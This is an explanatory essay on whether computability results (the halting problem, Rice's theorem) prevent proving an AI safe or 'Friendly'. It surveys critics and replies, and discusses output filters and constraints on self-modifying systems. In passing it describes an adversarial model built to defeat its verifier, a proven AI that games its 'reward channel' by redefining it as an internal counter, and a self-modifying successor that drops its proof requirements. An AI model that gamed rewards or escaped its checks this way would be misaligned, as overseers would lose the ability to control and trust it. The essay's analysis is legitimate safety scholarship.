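# Rice's theorem, the halting problem and the verification of Friendly AI

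## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem say?

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an advanced artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written for a non-profit, the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) described the aim as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such systems might quickly improve themselves far past the human level, so Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or holds false beliefs. In a summary written before it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, the institute emphasized permanence and referred to benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". An AI is provably Friendly if somebody has defined these requirements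 precisely and proved that the system satisfies them.

Since the early 2000s critics have answered that no such proof can exist, because computability theory forbids it. Computability theory is the part of mathematical logic that deals with what algorithms can and can't do, and the critics rely on two of its results. One is the undecidability of the halting problem: no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. The other is Rice's theorem, which extends this from stopping to nearly everything else a program might do. Neither result is in any doubt, and both have short proofs. What people dispute is whether they bear on an AI that someone designs with a proof in mind, and that depends heavily on small words in the statements, "every" above all. (A separate obstacle, which comes from Löb's theorem in logic, concerns an AI that has to trust its own proofs.)

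### Programs and decidable questions

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. The standard mathematical model comes from Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing's machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The current state and the symbol on the current square determine what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. The program is the table of these rules.

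Turing then coded each table as a whole number. The machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever has a table of four lines, and its number is 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Since a program is a number, one program can take another, or even itself, as its input. The same behaviour also has many different numbers, because adding a line that the machine never uses changes the number but not the printed digits.

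One of these machines is universal: when its tape contains a description of any other machine, it prints the sequence that the other machine would have printed. A programmer would now call it an interpreter. A programming language is general-purpose, or Turing-complete, if programs in it can do everything that Turing machines can do. Almost all ordinary languages are Turing-complete if one ignores limits on memory.

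A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the correct answer for every program. For example, whether a program's text contains the letter z is decidable. An algorithm that is right about nearly all programs isn't enough, and neither is one that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. The usual proof that it is undecidable, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out in a paragraph, goes by contradiction. Suppose there is a program *H* that takes any program *p* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs for ever". Then anyone can write the following program *q*, with *H* as a subroutine:

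1. Take a program *p* as input.
2. Run *H* to find out whether *p* halts when its input is *p*'s own text.
3. If the output of *H* is "halts", go into an endless loop. If it is "runs for ever", stop at once.

Suppose *q* runs on its own text. If *q* halts, then *H*, being correct, must have output "halts" in step 2, so *q* went into the loop and doesn't halt. If *q* doesn't halt, then *H* must have output "runs for ever", so *q* halted. Both cases are contradictory, and *H* is the only part of *q* that isn't ordinary code, so *H* cannot exist.

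For any program offered as a halting checker, the recipe yields a specific *q* on which it fails. If the checker never gives a wrong answer, it can give no answer on *q*, so step 2 never ends and *q* runs for ever. A person who trusts the checker therefore knows that *q* runs for ever, although the checker will never output this. Adding this fact to the checker doesn't solve the problem, because the recipe then yields a new *q* on which the patched version fails.

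The halting problem is easy for programs that stop, because running them long enough shows that they do. Hamkins and Nenu point out that repeating loops are easy too, because a program that returns to exactly the same configuration will repeat forever, and an observer can spot the repeat. The hard cases are programs that neither stop nor repeat, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for a counterexample to a true conjecture.

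### Rice's theorem

Halting is nothing special in this respect, as Rice showed in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). The modern form of the theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves in full, runs roughly as follows. Number all the programs in a general-purpose language. Let *I* be a set of these numbers such that whenever program *j* is in *I*, and program *k* computes the same function as *j*, then *k* is in *I* as well. If *I* contains some programs but not all of them, no algorithm can decide which programs belong to *I*. (Two programs compute the same function if they give the same outputs on the same inputs, and also give no output on the same inputs.)

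In short, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written, which is the condition on *I*. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

"Gives an output on every input" and "adds two numbers correctly" are both semantic and non-trivial, so no algorithm decides either. "Has under 100 lines" isn't semantic, since adding useless lines doesn't change the function the program computes, and counting the lines decides it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Rice's theorem to challenge AI safety but makes the same exception for machines with at most 100 states. "Computes the same function as some program or other" is semantic but trivial, because every program has this property,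 so an algorithm that always answers yes decides it. "Stops within a thousand steps on input 0" isn't semantic, though it sounds like behaviour, because running time isn't part of the function a program computes. Simulating the program for a thousand steps decides it.

Rice concluded that there is no effective general method for getting any information at all from a program about the set of its outputs. In the next sentence he conceded that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", which matters a good deal for Friendly AI.

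### Why no perfect safety checker exists

Friendliness in Yudkowsky's 2001 sense means external behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, whatever the AI's internal design. Once made precise, it is therefore a semantic property, and it is plainly non-trivial. The full notion is so hard to define that it helps to work with a much cruder one, in which a program is safe if it never performs one fixed forbidden act, such as sending a particular command, on any input.

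Suppose there were a perfect safety checker *S*, which always finishes and correctly labels every program "safe" or "unsafe". Take any program *p* and input *x* whose halting is in question, and write a new program *t*:

1. Run *p* on *x* inside an interpreter that discards whatever *p* outputs.
2. If *p* finishes, do the forbidden act.

The interpreter is there because *p* might otherwise perform the forbidden act itself. With the interpreter, *t* performs the forbidden act if and only if *p* halts. When *S* is given the text of *t*, the label "safe" therefore means that *p* never halts, and "unsafe" means that it does. *S* finishes by assumption, and *t* never has to be run. The procedure would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so *S* cannot exist.

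This kind of argument, which turns a solution of one problem into a solution of another, is called a reduction. The same reduction proves Rice's theorem. If some program *a* has a semantic property that a program with no output lacks, then the program "run *p* on *x*, discard the output, and do what *a* does" has the property if and only if *p* halts on *x*. If a program with no output does have the property, as with safety, the argument applies to the property's negation instead.

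The safety version is older than the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. If printing 0 is the forbidden act, this is the safety problem. Hamkins and Nenu observe that Turing's paper never states the halting problem or uses the word "halt", and that his machines are meant to print digits for ever. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and the name first appears in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu list writers who credit Turing with the theorem, including Hamkins himself in 2021. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing and halting problems translate into each other so easily: a program can be made to print a special symbol just before it stops, or to stop when the symbol appears.

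The result can also be proved directly, without using the halting problem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), who restate these theorems for AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. Their hypothetical verifier takes a model's code and determines whether all the model's outputs would pass the judge. An adversary can then build a model that contains the verifier's code, can reproduce its own code, and runs the verifier on itself. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces an output that the judge rejects, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it produces acceptable outputs, so the verdict is wrong either way. Melo and colleagues stress that the result concerns an arbitrary AI, and they argue for building models out of proven parts.

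A definition of this sort has to settle how to treat a program that never outputs anything. Such a program passes the test "never does the forbidden act" but fails a test that demands an acceptable output for every input. Friendliness includes both kinds of requirement, since Yudkowsky asked for benefit as well as the absence of harm, and Rice's theorem covers both. They aren't equally hard to decide, though. The central example in Turing's paper is the property of producing digits without end, and Hamkins and Nenu explain that this is strictly harder to decide than halting, because even a device that could answer every halting question would not be enough. The requirement that a program go on doing something useful forever has the same logical form.

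### Sound, complete and always-halting verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that examines a program and reports whether it has a stated property. It is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property, complete if it approves every program that has it, and always-halting if it gives an answer for every program. A verifier with all three qualities, for all programs in a general-purpose language, would be a decision algorithm, and Rice's theorem excludes only that combination.

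Rice's theorem does not rule out a verifier that is sound and always halts, as long as it need not be complete. A procedure that rejects everything meets this standard but is useless. A better verifier can approve many good programs and no bad ones, and reject the rest or return "don't know". Dropping soundness instead is also possible, since a procedure that approves everything is complete and always halts, but people worried about dangerous AI would not want a verifier that can approve bad programs.

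Giving up the guarantee of halting does not help when the property to be verified is safety. A procedure can eventually detect any unsafe program by running it on more and more inputs, for more and more steps each, until the forbidden act occurs. Suppose there were also a sound verifier that eventually approved every safe program but might run for ever on unsafe ones. Since every program is either safe or unsafe, running the two procedures side by side would always produce a correct answer. Together they would be a perfect, always-halting safety checker, which the reduction has just excluded. This is an instance of a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Emil Post in 1944: a set is computable exactly if one procedure can list its members and another can list its non-members.

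The results in Rice's paper imply that a procedure can list the unsafe programs but not the safe ones. Rice proved that a procedure can list all the programs whose outputs include a given number, which can be read as the code of the forbidden command. Rice also proved that no procedure can list all the programs with a given non-trivial property if the silent program has that property, and the silent program is safe.

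A sound verifier for a property of the form "never does X" therefore can't be complete. It will fail to approve some safe programs however long it runs. This also applies to a verifier that searches for proofs in a formal system, where the limit is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The adversarial model from Melo and colleagues is an example of a safe program that a sound verifier fails to approve if the verifier always halts. The verifier can't approve this model, because approval would trigger the bad output. It therefore rejects the model, which then never produces that output.

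Gumbau Mezquita's version of the trade-off requires tractability, meaning a feasible running time, instead of guaranteed halting. This is a stronger requirement, and a verifier can fail to meet it even on decidable questions. Whether halting is decidable also depends on which programs the verifier must handle. If they contain no loops or recursion, for instance, they all halt, so the answer to the halting question is always yes.

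### Programs that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that revises its own code. As far as computability goes, self-revising programs are no more unpredictable as a class than ordinary ones, and theorems about programs with fixed texts apply to them too.

Turing's universal machine shows why. It stores the rules of the machine it imitates on its tape, alongside the data, and carries out each step by looking up the relevant rule there. The stored rules can change even though the universal machine's own rules are fixed, and Turing wrote that they could be "taken out and exchanged for others". If some of the stored rules write on the part of the tape that holds the rules, the imitated program changes itself as it runs, while the universal machine keeps looking up whatever is currently written there.

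Suppose that after its thousandth run, a program replaces its sorting routine with a faster one it has generated. A program that never changes can behave identically if it keeps the text of the sorting routine in a variable and interprets it each time. The same is true of a system that rewrites all of its code a million times. The interpreter and the first version of the code together form one fixed program, and every later version is data produced during its run. Anything the system learns from the world while running is input.

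Self-modifying programs therefore compute exactly the functions that fixed programs compute, and Rice's theorem applies to them too. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable operation that maps the number of the present program to the number of the next. The paper proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether the next version of a system certified safe today will also be safe. It also shows that this follows from applying Rice's theorem to the property of preserving safety instead of to safety itself, as the interpreter argument would suggest.

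Self-modification does change how much a person can learn by reading the code. An ordinary program runs the code that the person read, but if a program rewrites itself, most of the code that matters may not exist yet when the person reads it.

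## How were the theorems used against Friendly AI?

Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must work on every program. A Friendly AI would be one program, or a line of successors, and its designers would choose the code. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that nobody can prove an AI Friendly, and a critic who draws that conclusion needs another premise. Critics supplied different premises between about 2000 and 2013, mostly on mailing lists and in blog comments. It helps to consider their arguments separately, because a good reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

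### No algorithm decides it, so nobody can prove it

The simplest argument appeared in comments on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s, and on its offshoot LessWrong. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Whether an AI is Friendly depends on what it does, and some programs are Friendly while others aren't. Friendliness is therefore a non-trivial semantic property.
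2. No algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program (Rice's theorem).
3. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is Friendly.
4. If no algorithm can decide this for every program, nobody can prove it for any particular program.
5. So nobody can prove that an AI is Friendly.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct, provided that Friendliness is defined precisely in terms of outward behaviour. The critics added step 4 themselves, and it is false as a general rule. Whether a program adds two numbers correctly is undecidable in the same sense, but it is easy to prove that a one-line addition program does. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a reply from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, gives the similar example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then halts.

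Neither program is intelligent, so a critic can still hold that nobody could prove an AI's good behaviour, but would have to explain why. Rice's theorem doesn't give a reason, because it rules out a general method for checking all programs and doesn't show that any particular program can't be checked.

Step 4 is much more plausible if it is restricted to finished programs that come with no account of how they were designed. No method for proving Friendliness will work on every such program, and a program produced by trial and error may have no readable structure to help. Some defenders of Friendly AI on LessWrong accepted this, but answered that they meant to build the proof together with the program, from the bottom up, which is a very different task from analysing a stranger's code. If that answer is right, the dispute is mostly about engineering and whether anyone could build an AI the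 way people build verified software.

Other critics of the period didn't rely on undecidability. In October 2009 a member of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, proposed to write down the requirements for a friendly AI, develop automated tests for them, and then refine prototypes until one passed. Mahoney (2009), in *Re: to-do list for strong, nice AI*, answered that the definition alone would take about 10<sup>17</sup> bits, because it would have to cover what ten billion people want, and each of them knows about ten million bits that nobody else knows. Mahoney thought the tests were hopeless too, because a friendliness test is only as trustworthy as the tester, who might be lying, and because nobody can grade the answers of something more intelligent than themselves.

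The proposer gave a counterexample to the last point. An examiner can encrypt a message and ask for the private key, which is easy to check but very hard to find. Mahoney replied that the AI might report that no fast method exists, and the examiner couldn't tell whether this was right.

These worries arise before Rice's theorem can apply, because the theorem covers only precisely defined properties. If nobody can define Friendliness, nobody can prove or decide whether a program has it. The figure of 10<sup>17</sup> bits isn't a firm lower limit. Mahoney admitted that the definition in the same message (roughly, "do what people want") was short because it referred to human brains instead of describing what they contain. An AI's goal might also refer to them in this way.

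One commenter on Overcoming Bias reached the critics' conclusion by arguing that an AI that hasn't yet decided between two actions doesn't know which one it will take. If a superintelligence doesn't know this about itself, the commenter said, its less intelligent makers can't know it either, so they can't prove that it won't turn the universe into paperclips. Another commenter replied that the author of a chess program may have no idea what move it will make next, but can probably prove from the source code that the move will be legal. The first commenter answered that an intelligent player could always try to cheat, so a program whose output is so rigidly restricted isn't intelligent.

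This last answer goes far beyond Rice's theorem, since it makes intelligence itself the obstacle to proof.

### Unbounded learning or provability

The AI researcher Mark Waser put a similar conflict in more technical terms in *Got Risk? Debating Eliezer Yudkowsky About "AIs that prove changes correct"*. Waser claimed that a system can have unbounded learning or provability, but never both. On this view somebody might well prove things about a limited AI, but the proof would cost it the ability that makes advanced AI worth building. To get there from Rice's theorem, the argument needs roughly these steps:

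1. A system with unbounded learning can come to do whatever any program can do, so it must be able to run arbitrary programs.
2. By Rice's theorem, nobody can prove anything non-trivial about the behaviour of a system that can run arbitrary programs.
3. So nobody can prove anything non-trivial about the behaviour of a system with unbounded learning.

Step 2 is a claim about what people can prove of one powerful machine, whereas Rice's theorem is about sorting all machines into those that have a property and those that don't. The theorem has two conditions, which Grinnell College's *Rice’s Theorem* (2022) sets out for students: the property must be non-trivial, and it must be semantic. Neither condition concerns how powerful an individual machine is.

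The replacement is false. Suppose an interpreter can run any program, and a filter around it passes on all the program's output except one forbidden command, which it drops. A learning program inside this system could acquire any skill that a program can have and rewrite itself any number of times, but the system would still never issue the command, because all output goes through the filter. "Never issues this command" is a non-trivial semantic property, so such a property can be proved for a system that runs arbitrary programs.

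This falls far short of Friendliness. The inner program could still do harm through the outputs that the filter allows, for instance by persuading a person to issue the command. A filter that blocked every harmful output would have to recognize harm, which is most of the difficulty.

Waser's claim is partly right, because undecidability can affect a single fixed program if its input varies. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every possible input, whether a universal machine will halt. If what an AI learns counts as input, then no algorithm can tell, for every possible body of learned material, how the AI will behave. But a proof of safety doesn't have to work case by case. The proof about the filter covers all possible learned material at once, without predicting what the system will do in any particular case. A designer needs to know whether the interesting safety properties allow proofs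 of this kind.

Step 1 is also open to doubt, because "unbounded learning" and "can run any program" are different ideas. In an analysis of self-improving AI, J. S. Hall asks whether there is a level of capability at which a learning program can improve itself without limit. Hall calls this hypothetical capability "universality", by analogy with the universality of computers, but distinguishes between the two. If humans can eventually build an AI that equals a human, that AI could then build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either the humans or the AI could keep improving forever.

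An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it learns nothing until someone gives it a program that learns. So universality in computing doesn't guarantee unbounded learning. Waser needs the converse, that unbounded learning requires the power to run arbitrary programs, and Hall's distinction doesn't rule that out. Whether it does depends on what a generally intelligent machine has to do, which is hard to settle by definition.

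A milder argument of this type also circulated on LessWrong. It held that a language in which every program is sure to terminate can't be Turing-complete, so a designer who insists on proofs has to give up the full power of a general-purpose language. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can prove that one program terminates even if the language also contains programs that don't. Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* instead looks for an impossibility proof in Shane Legg's result that certain very powerful prediction algorithms can't be discovered through mathematical analysis.

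### John Clark's endless loop

John Clark attacked a different part of the Friendly AI program by arguing that a mind with a permanently fixed goal couldn't work. According to the earlier arguments, an AI might have stable, benevolent goals, but no one could prove it.

The idea grew out of an older interest in problems that nobody can finish. Around 2000, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, Clark's *Re: Immortality* described a simple machine that tests one number after another and stops if it finds a counterexample to an old conjecture. If the conjecture is undecidable, in the sense that nobody can prove it and no counterexample exists, people might search for a proof or a counterexample for billions of years. Clark added that they would never find out that it was undecidable. This is correct, because anyone who established that no counterexample exists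 would have shown that the conjecture is true, which would settle the question.

By 2009 Clark was using the halting problem against fixed goals on SL4. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, described the argument while replying to it in Powell (2009), *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*. In steps, it comes to this:

1. A mind with a fixed goal never gives up on what it is trying to do.
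2. Some tasks have no end, and by Turing's result no general method can recognize all of them in advance.
3. So a mind with a fixed goal will sooner or later start on such a task and stay in an endless loop.
4. A mind can escape only if it can get bored and change its goals.
5. So a mind that works must be able to change its goals, and a Friendly AI, whose goals are supposed to be permanent, won't work.

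Step 2 is true, but step 1, which Clark adds to the theorem, confuses a fixed goal with a fixed method. Powell wrote that a mind that keeps trying the same thing forever "isn't a 'fixed goal mind', it's a moron." Powell also pointed out that getting bored and giving up is computationally no different from running a separate thread (a second process that works alongside the first). Both are ways of noticing a lack of progress and trying something else.

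It is easy to write a program that has a fixed goal and doesn't get stuck:

1. Choose the task that currently looks most useful for the goal.
2. Work on it for a set number of steps.
3. If the task is finished, use the result. If it isn't, save the work, allow twice as many steps for the next attempt, and lower the task's priority for now.
4. Go back to step 1.

A program can use a clock to determine when to leave a task, without knowing whether the task would ever end and without changing its goal. It may leave a task one step before the answer, but if it keeps returning to every task, it will eventually finish each one that can be finished.

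Running tasks in parallel works equally well. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Rice's theorem* uses this method to find out whether a function gives an output on at least one input, and a run that never ends doesn't hold up the others. If no run ever finishes, the procedure continues forever without an answer, so the halting problem remains, but the program can get on with other tasks without solving it.

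Changeable goals wouldn't solve it either. As Powell noted, a non-fixed goal system doesn't make anyone immune to the halting problem. A mind that gets bored is still running some procedure for deciding when to quit, and that procedure will sometimes quit too early or too late. (Powell also argued that real computers escape the halting problem because their memory is finite, but the answer to Clark doesn't depend on this.)

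Clark's step 4 treats giving up on a task as a change of goals. Yudkowsky (2002) had complained about this sort of confusion years earlier in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, which replied to a message of Clark's by asking why nobody in the discussion was distinguishing supergoals from subgoals. A supergoal is an AI's ultimate aim, and a subgoal is a means to it. Proving a conjecture would normally be a subgoal, so an AI that drops the attempt after a week because its time is better spent elsewhere is still serving the same supergoal.

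In the message that Yudkowsky was answering, Clark had argued for a fixed preference. Clark wrote that an AI able to improve itself could also destroy itself, so a successful one would need a built-in preference for improving itself over destroying itself, "hardwired at the very lowest level". Such an AI, like a human, would find matters of survival "not boring at all". In 2002, then, Clark thought that an AI could get bored with some things while one basic preference stayed fixed. This is roughly what defenders of fixed supergoals meant, and it is hard to reconcile with the later argument.

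Clark's worry is justified in one case. If an AI's only supergoal is to find a counterexample, and none exists, it will search forever, however often it switches methods. The problem is the goal, and it is the designer's job to change it. Friendliness isn't this kind of task, because an AI that keeps benefiting people has no end point to reach, and its designers want it to run indefinitely.

Clark's argument also assumes that an AI has one overall goal that is either fixed or changeable. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, denies that advanced AI needs such a goal. Drexler argues that developers select AI systems for doing tasks well, not for surviving, so by default they get systems that apply their intelligence when somebody asks them to. Large projects could then combine many such systems, each with a task of limited scope, authority and resources, while people choose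 among the plans. Clark replied the next day on an Extropian discussion group, continuing a dispute over AI and goals that has lasted more than twenty years. If Drexler is right, Clark's loop isn't a danger for these systems, since every task includes a limit on resources, but they also aren't the self-directed AI with permanent goals that Yudkowsky set out to make safe.

### Yampolskiy and the recent revival

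The simplest argument, from undecidability to unprovability, has lasted best. Its best-known recent advocate is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who was at first closer to the opposing view. In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox (2014) challenged researchers to develop systems with human-friendly values "that they provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement". Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, whose own program had the same goal.

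Yampolskiy's later paper *Unpredictability of AI* lists Rice's theorem among the established impossibility results that bear strongly on whether people can predict what intelligent systems will do, and treats unpredictability as a problem for software verification and AI safety. But an argument that nobody can foresee an AI's particular actions doesn't yet show that nobody can prove a limit on them. For example, we can be certain that a chess program's next move will be legal without knowing which move it will make.

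Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* goes further and concludes that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. Yampolskiy argues that people can at best make AI safer, never 100% safe, and that anything less than 100% is insufficient when human survival is at stake. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" meaning that somebody has proved impossibility from stated axioms and "impossible" meaning just "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky had only used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy aims for the first, with mathematical proofs where possible and other arguments elsewhere.

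Rice's theorem is an impossibility of the first sort, but it rules out a perfect checker for all programs. To conclude from it that no AI can be 100% safe, Yampolskiy would need step 4 of the simple argument again, and the demand for certainty doesn't supply that step. Every program a sound verifier approves meets the 100% standard for the property it checks. The safe programs it rejects may be a serious practical problem if they include every AI anyone wants to build, but the theorem doesn't imply that they will.

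The early steps of the argument are also disputed. Matthew Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) developed a formalism for traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. Contrary to Alfonseca and colleagues, it found that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether such traits are decidable. One possible reason is the theorem's second condition, that the property be semantic. If being moral depends partly on why a machine acts as it does, two machines with identical outputs might differ in morality. Morality would then not be a semantic property, and Rice's theorem wouldn't apply to it. This possibility doesn't arise for Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, which was about external behaviour.

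The papers by Gumbau Mezquita and by Melo and colleagues make similar arguments, and their theorems are also about a procedure that must handle every program.

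## Does a limit on checking all programs apply to one program?

The standard reply to the critics is that a limit on checking every program doesn't rule out proving one program safe. The reply is logically correct, but it helps a designer less than one might hope.

### Every program and this program

Suppose again that a program is safe if it never performs one fixed forbidden act on any input. Rice's theorem implies that every safety checker fails on at least one program. That program may differ from checker to checker, and a given checker may still be right about the program a designer cares about.

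Undecidability can't apply to a single program. Any fixed program is either safe or not, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer about it. A correct algorithm therefore exists, but this doesn't help in finding out which of the two it is.

Undecidability means that a sound verifier can't be complete, so any given sound proof system leaves some safe programs without a proof of safety. The critics need the much stronger claim that every AI worth building is one of those programs. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

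The LessWrong post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* mistakenly took Rice's theorem to rule out every argument in which one agent reads another's source code and learns how it will act. Someone replied with the program "return 0", which plainly halts. It is just as easy to show that a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" never deletes a file, because it carries out one instruction, which doesn't delete anything, and then stops.

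The difficulty comes from much stranger programs. Another LessWrong commenter wrote a function that takes two numbers *a* and *b*, runs some Turing machine for *a* steps, and returns *a* + *b* − 1 if the machine has halted by then and *a* + *b* if it hasn't. This function adds correctly if and only if the machine never halts, so anyone who could always tell whether such a function adds correctly could also solve the halting problem. But someone writing a calculator doesn't have to write it this way.

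### A proof that ignores the planner

A better model of an AI than a one-line program is a controller for a chemical plant that contains a planner, which can be any program whatever. The controller repeats three steps:

1. Get a command from the planner.
2. If the command is "open the vent", replace it with "wait".
3. Send the command to the plant and go back to step 1.

The forbidden act is sending "open the vent". Only step 3 sends anything, and step 2 always runs just before it. If the planner proposes opening the vent, step 2 changes the command to "wait". Step 2 leaves any other command unchanged, so step 3 never sends "open the vent" in any round, however long the controller runs.

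This is the filter used to answer Waser, with the proof written out. It works with any planner, and nobody has to find out whether the planner will ever propose opening the vent. If the planner loops forever, the plant receives no more commands, which might be a disaster but isn't the forbidden act.

The proof assumes that the planner can't alter steps 2 and 3 and has no other way to reach the plant. A designer would also have to prove both assumptions.

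Filters also pose a problem for the critics, because they let a designer insist on proofs of this type of safety without giving up any useful behaviour. If a program is in fact safe, whether or not anyone can prove it, adding a filter that blocks the forbidden act does not change its outputs, because the program never attempts the act. But the filtered program has a short proof of safety. The designer gives up only certain ways of writing the code and a little speed.

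As before, this only works for acts that a simple test can recognize, and nobody has such a test for harm.

### Choosing a program that comes with a proof

It is often much easier to write a program with some property than to check whether an arbitrary program has it. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. But given one program, it is easy to write another that computes the same function, say by adding a routine at the start that provably does nothing.

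Defenders of Friendly AI want to use this difference. A designer considers only programs that come with a supposed proof of safety. A proof checker checks whether every line of each proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Since each proof is finite, the check always ends. The designer rejects every program whose proof fails and picks the most useful of the rest.

If the axioms are true, the checker is a sound but incomplete verifier. It rejects some safe programs, which is acceptable because the designer is looking for one good program and doesn't have to classify the others.

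Melo and colleagues propose a version of this strategy in the same paper that proves alignment undecidable. They argue that one can start from a finite set of operations with proofs of alignment and construct an enumerable set of AIs that also have such proofs. "Enumerable" means that a procedure can list the members one after another, even if the list never ends. Even an infinite list might not include a useful AI.

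### Yudkowsky's theorem about trying

A critic on LessWrong called it wrong-headed to expect proofs about what superintelligent machines will do to humanity in the long run. The critic said this would be social science on the scale of a planet, and people are already bad at proving things about complicated computer programs. A defender quoted *Knowability of FAI*, in which Yudkowsky proposed a particular theorem to aim for, and answered that the theorem would be about the AI's actions, not their consequences.

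Roughly, the theorem would state that if the transistors in a chip work as they should, the AI running on it "will always try to be Friendly". The theorem is about how the AI searches for actions. To prove it, the designers would first have to define "try to be Friendly" by writing down the AI's complete criterion for choosing among actions. This includes how the AI learns a model of reality from experience and how it identifies the parts of that model that matter to its goal. These processes all happen inside the chip.

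Yudkowsky didn't claim certainty about the world outside the program. Cosmic rays could hit all the transistors at the wrong moment and overwrite the program with an evil AI, or a deceiving demon could have fooled the designers into thinking there was a computer in front of them. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) repeats that the guarantee covers the AI's "internal search criterion for actions, rather than external consequences", and adds that the guarantee should survive a billion self-modifications in a row.

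Unlike Friendliness as Yudkowsky defined it in 2001, trying to be Friendly depends on how an AI works inside, so Rice's theorem as stated doesn't cover it. That alone doesn't help much. A program can run another program and replace its own criterion for choosing actions if the other program halts, so no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will keep its criterion. It probably helps more that the designers write the code themselves and can try to make every action pass through the criterion, just as every command to the chemical plant has to pass through step 2.

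The narrower target also leaves more that can go wrong. Jilk (2016) distinguishes an agent's intentions from its actions and their consequences, and argues that both people and the agent itself are strongly limited in how well they can predict consequences from actions. An AI that provably tries to help might therefore still do harm by mistake, as a well-meaning doctor might. A theorem about the chip wouldn't make such mistakes less likely, though better knowledge of the world would.

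### A machine that must never halt itself

In another LessWrong thread, a commenter argued that because of Rice's theorem people would almost have to evolve friendly AIs, much as they breed dogs that aren't aggressive. The commenter gave the example of an AI with a simpler goal than friendliness, which is never to halt itself. A designer can leave out an off switch, but a machine that can modify itself could add one. If the designer forbids that modification, the designer must also forbid the machine from removing the prohibition, and so on without end. Checking all possible self-modifications on all possible inputs is undecidable, so the commenter saw no way to solve the problem through design.

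The reply was that nobody has to check all possible modifications, because the machine makes them itself. Its designers can program it to make only those changes that it can prove, in a reasonable time, won't lead it to halt itself. It skips all the others, including many harmless ones. Rice's theorem is no obstacle to this, for the same reason that it is no obstacle to a human designer who considers only programs with proofs.

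The person who wrote the reply then noticed a gap in it. The machine might turn itself into a successor that never halts itself directly but no longer requires proofs for its changes, and the successor's next change could be fatal. The suggested patch was to allow only changes that provably leave the machine's behaviour the same, even though this might make it unable to repair itself. This would severely restrict an AI that is supposed to improve, because it could get faster at giving the same answers but could never give better ones.

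A less severe fix is to require a proof that the successor won't halt itself and will keep the whole rule, including this requirement. This single condition covers every later level, which stops the regress. But the machine must then prove that it can trust a successor that relies on proofs just as it does, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult.

### What the critics would have to prove

So Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof of Friendliness. This doesn't mean that such a proof exists, that anybody could find it, or that anybody could state what it would have to prove.

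Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, defined Friendliness as an invariant (a condition that stays true throughout) that a self-improving AI provably obeys. He was already worried that the designers might pick the wrong invariant. For instance, they might prove that an AI will always maximize its "reward channel", by which they mean a big green button attached to it. The AI could then make "reward channel" refer to an internal counter that is easy to increase, which would still match the formal definition. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would obey the theorem, "but you would have proved something unhelpful".

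The same message divides the work into four problems. The designers need a class of invariants that a self-improving AI can provably obey, an AI that proves it obeys the chosen invariant, a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and an intention that is good. Rice's theorem has nothing to do with the last problem and little to do with the translation. For the translation, Yudkowsky hoped only for a check that the AI could carry out with a confidence of, say, 90%.

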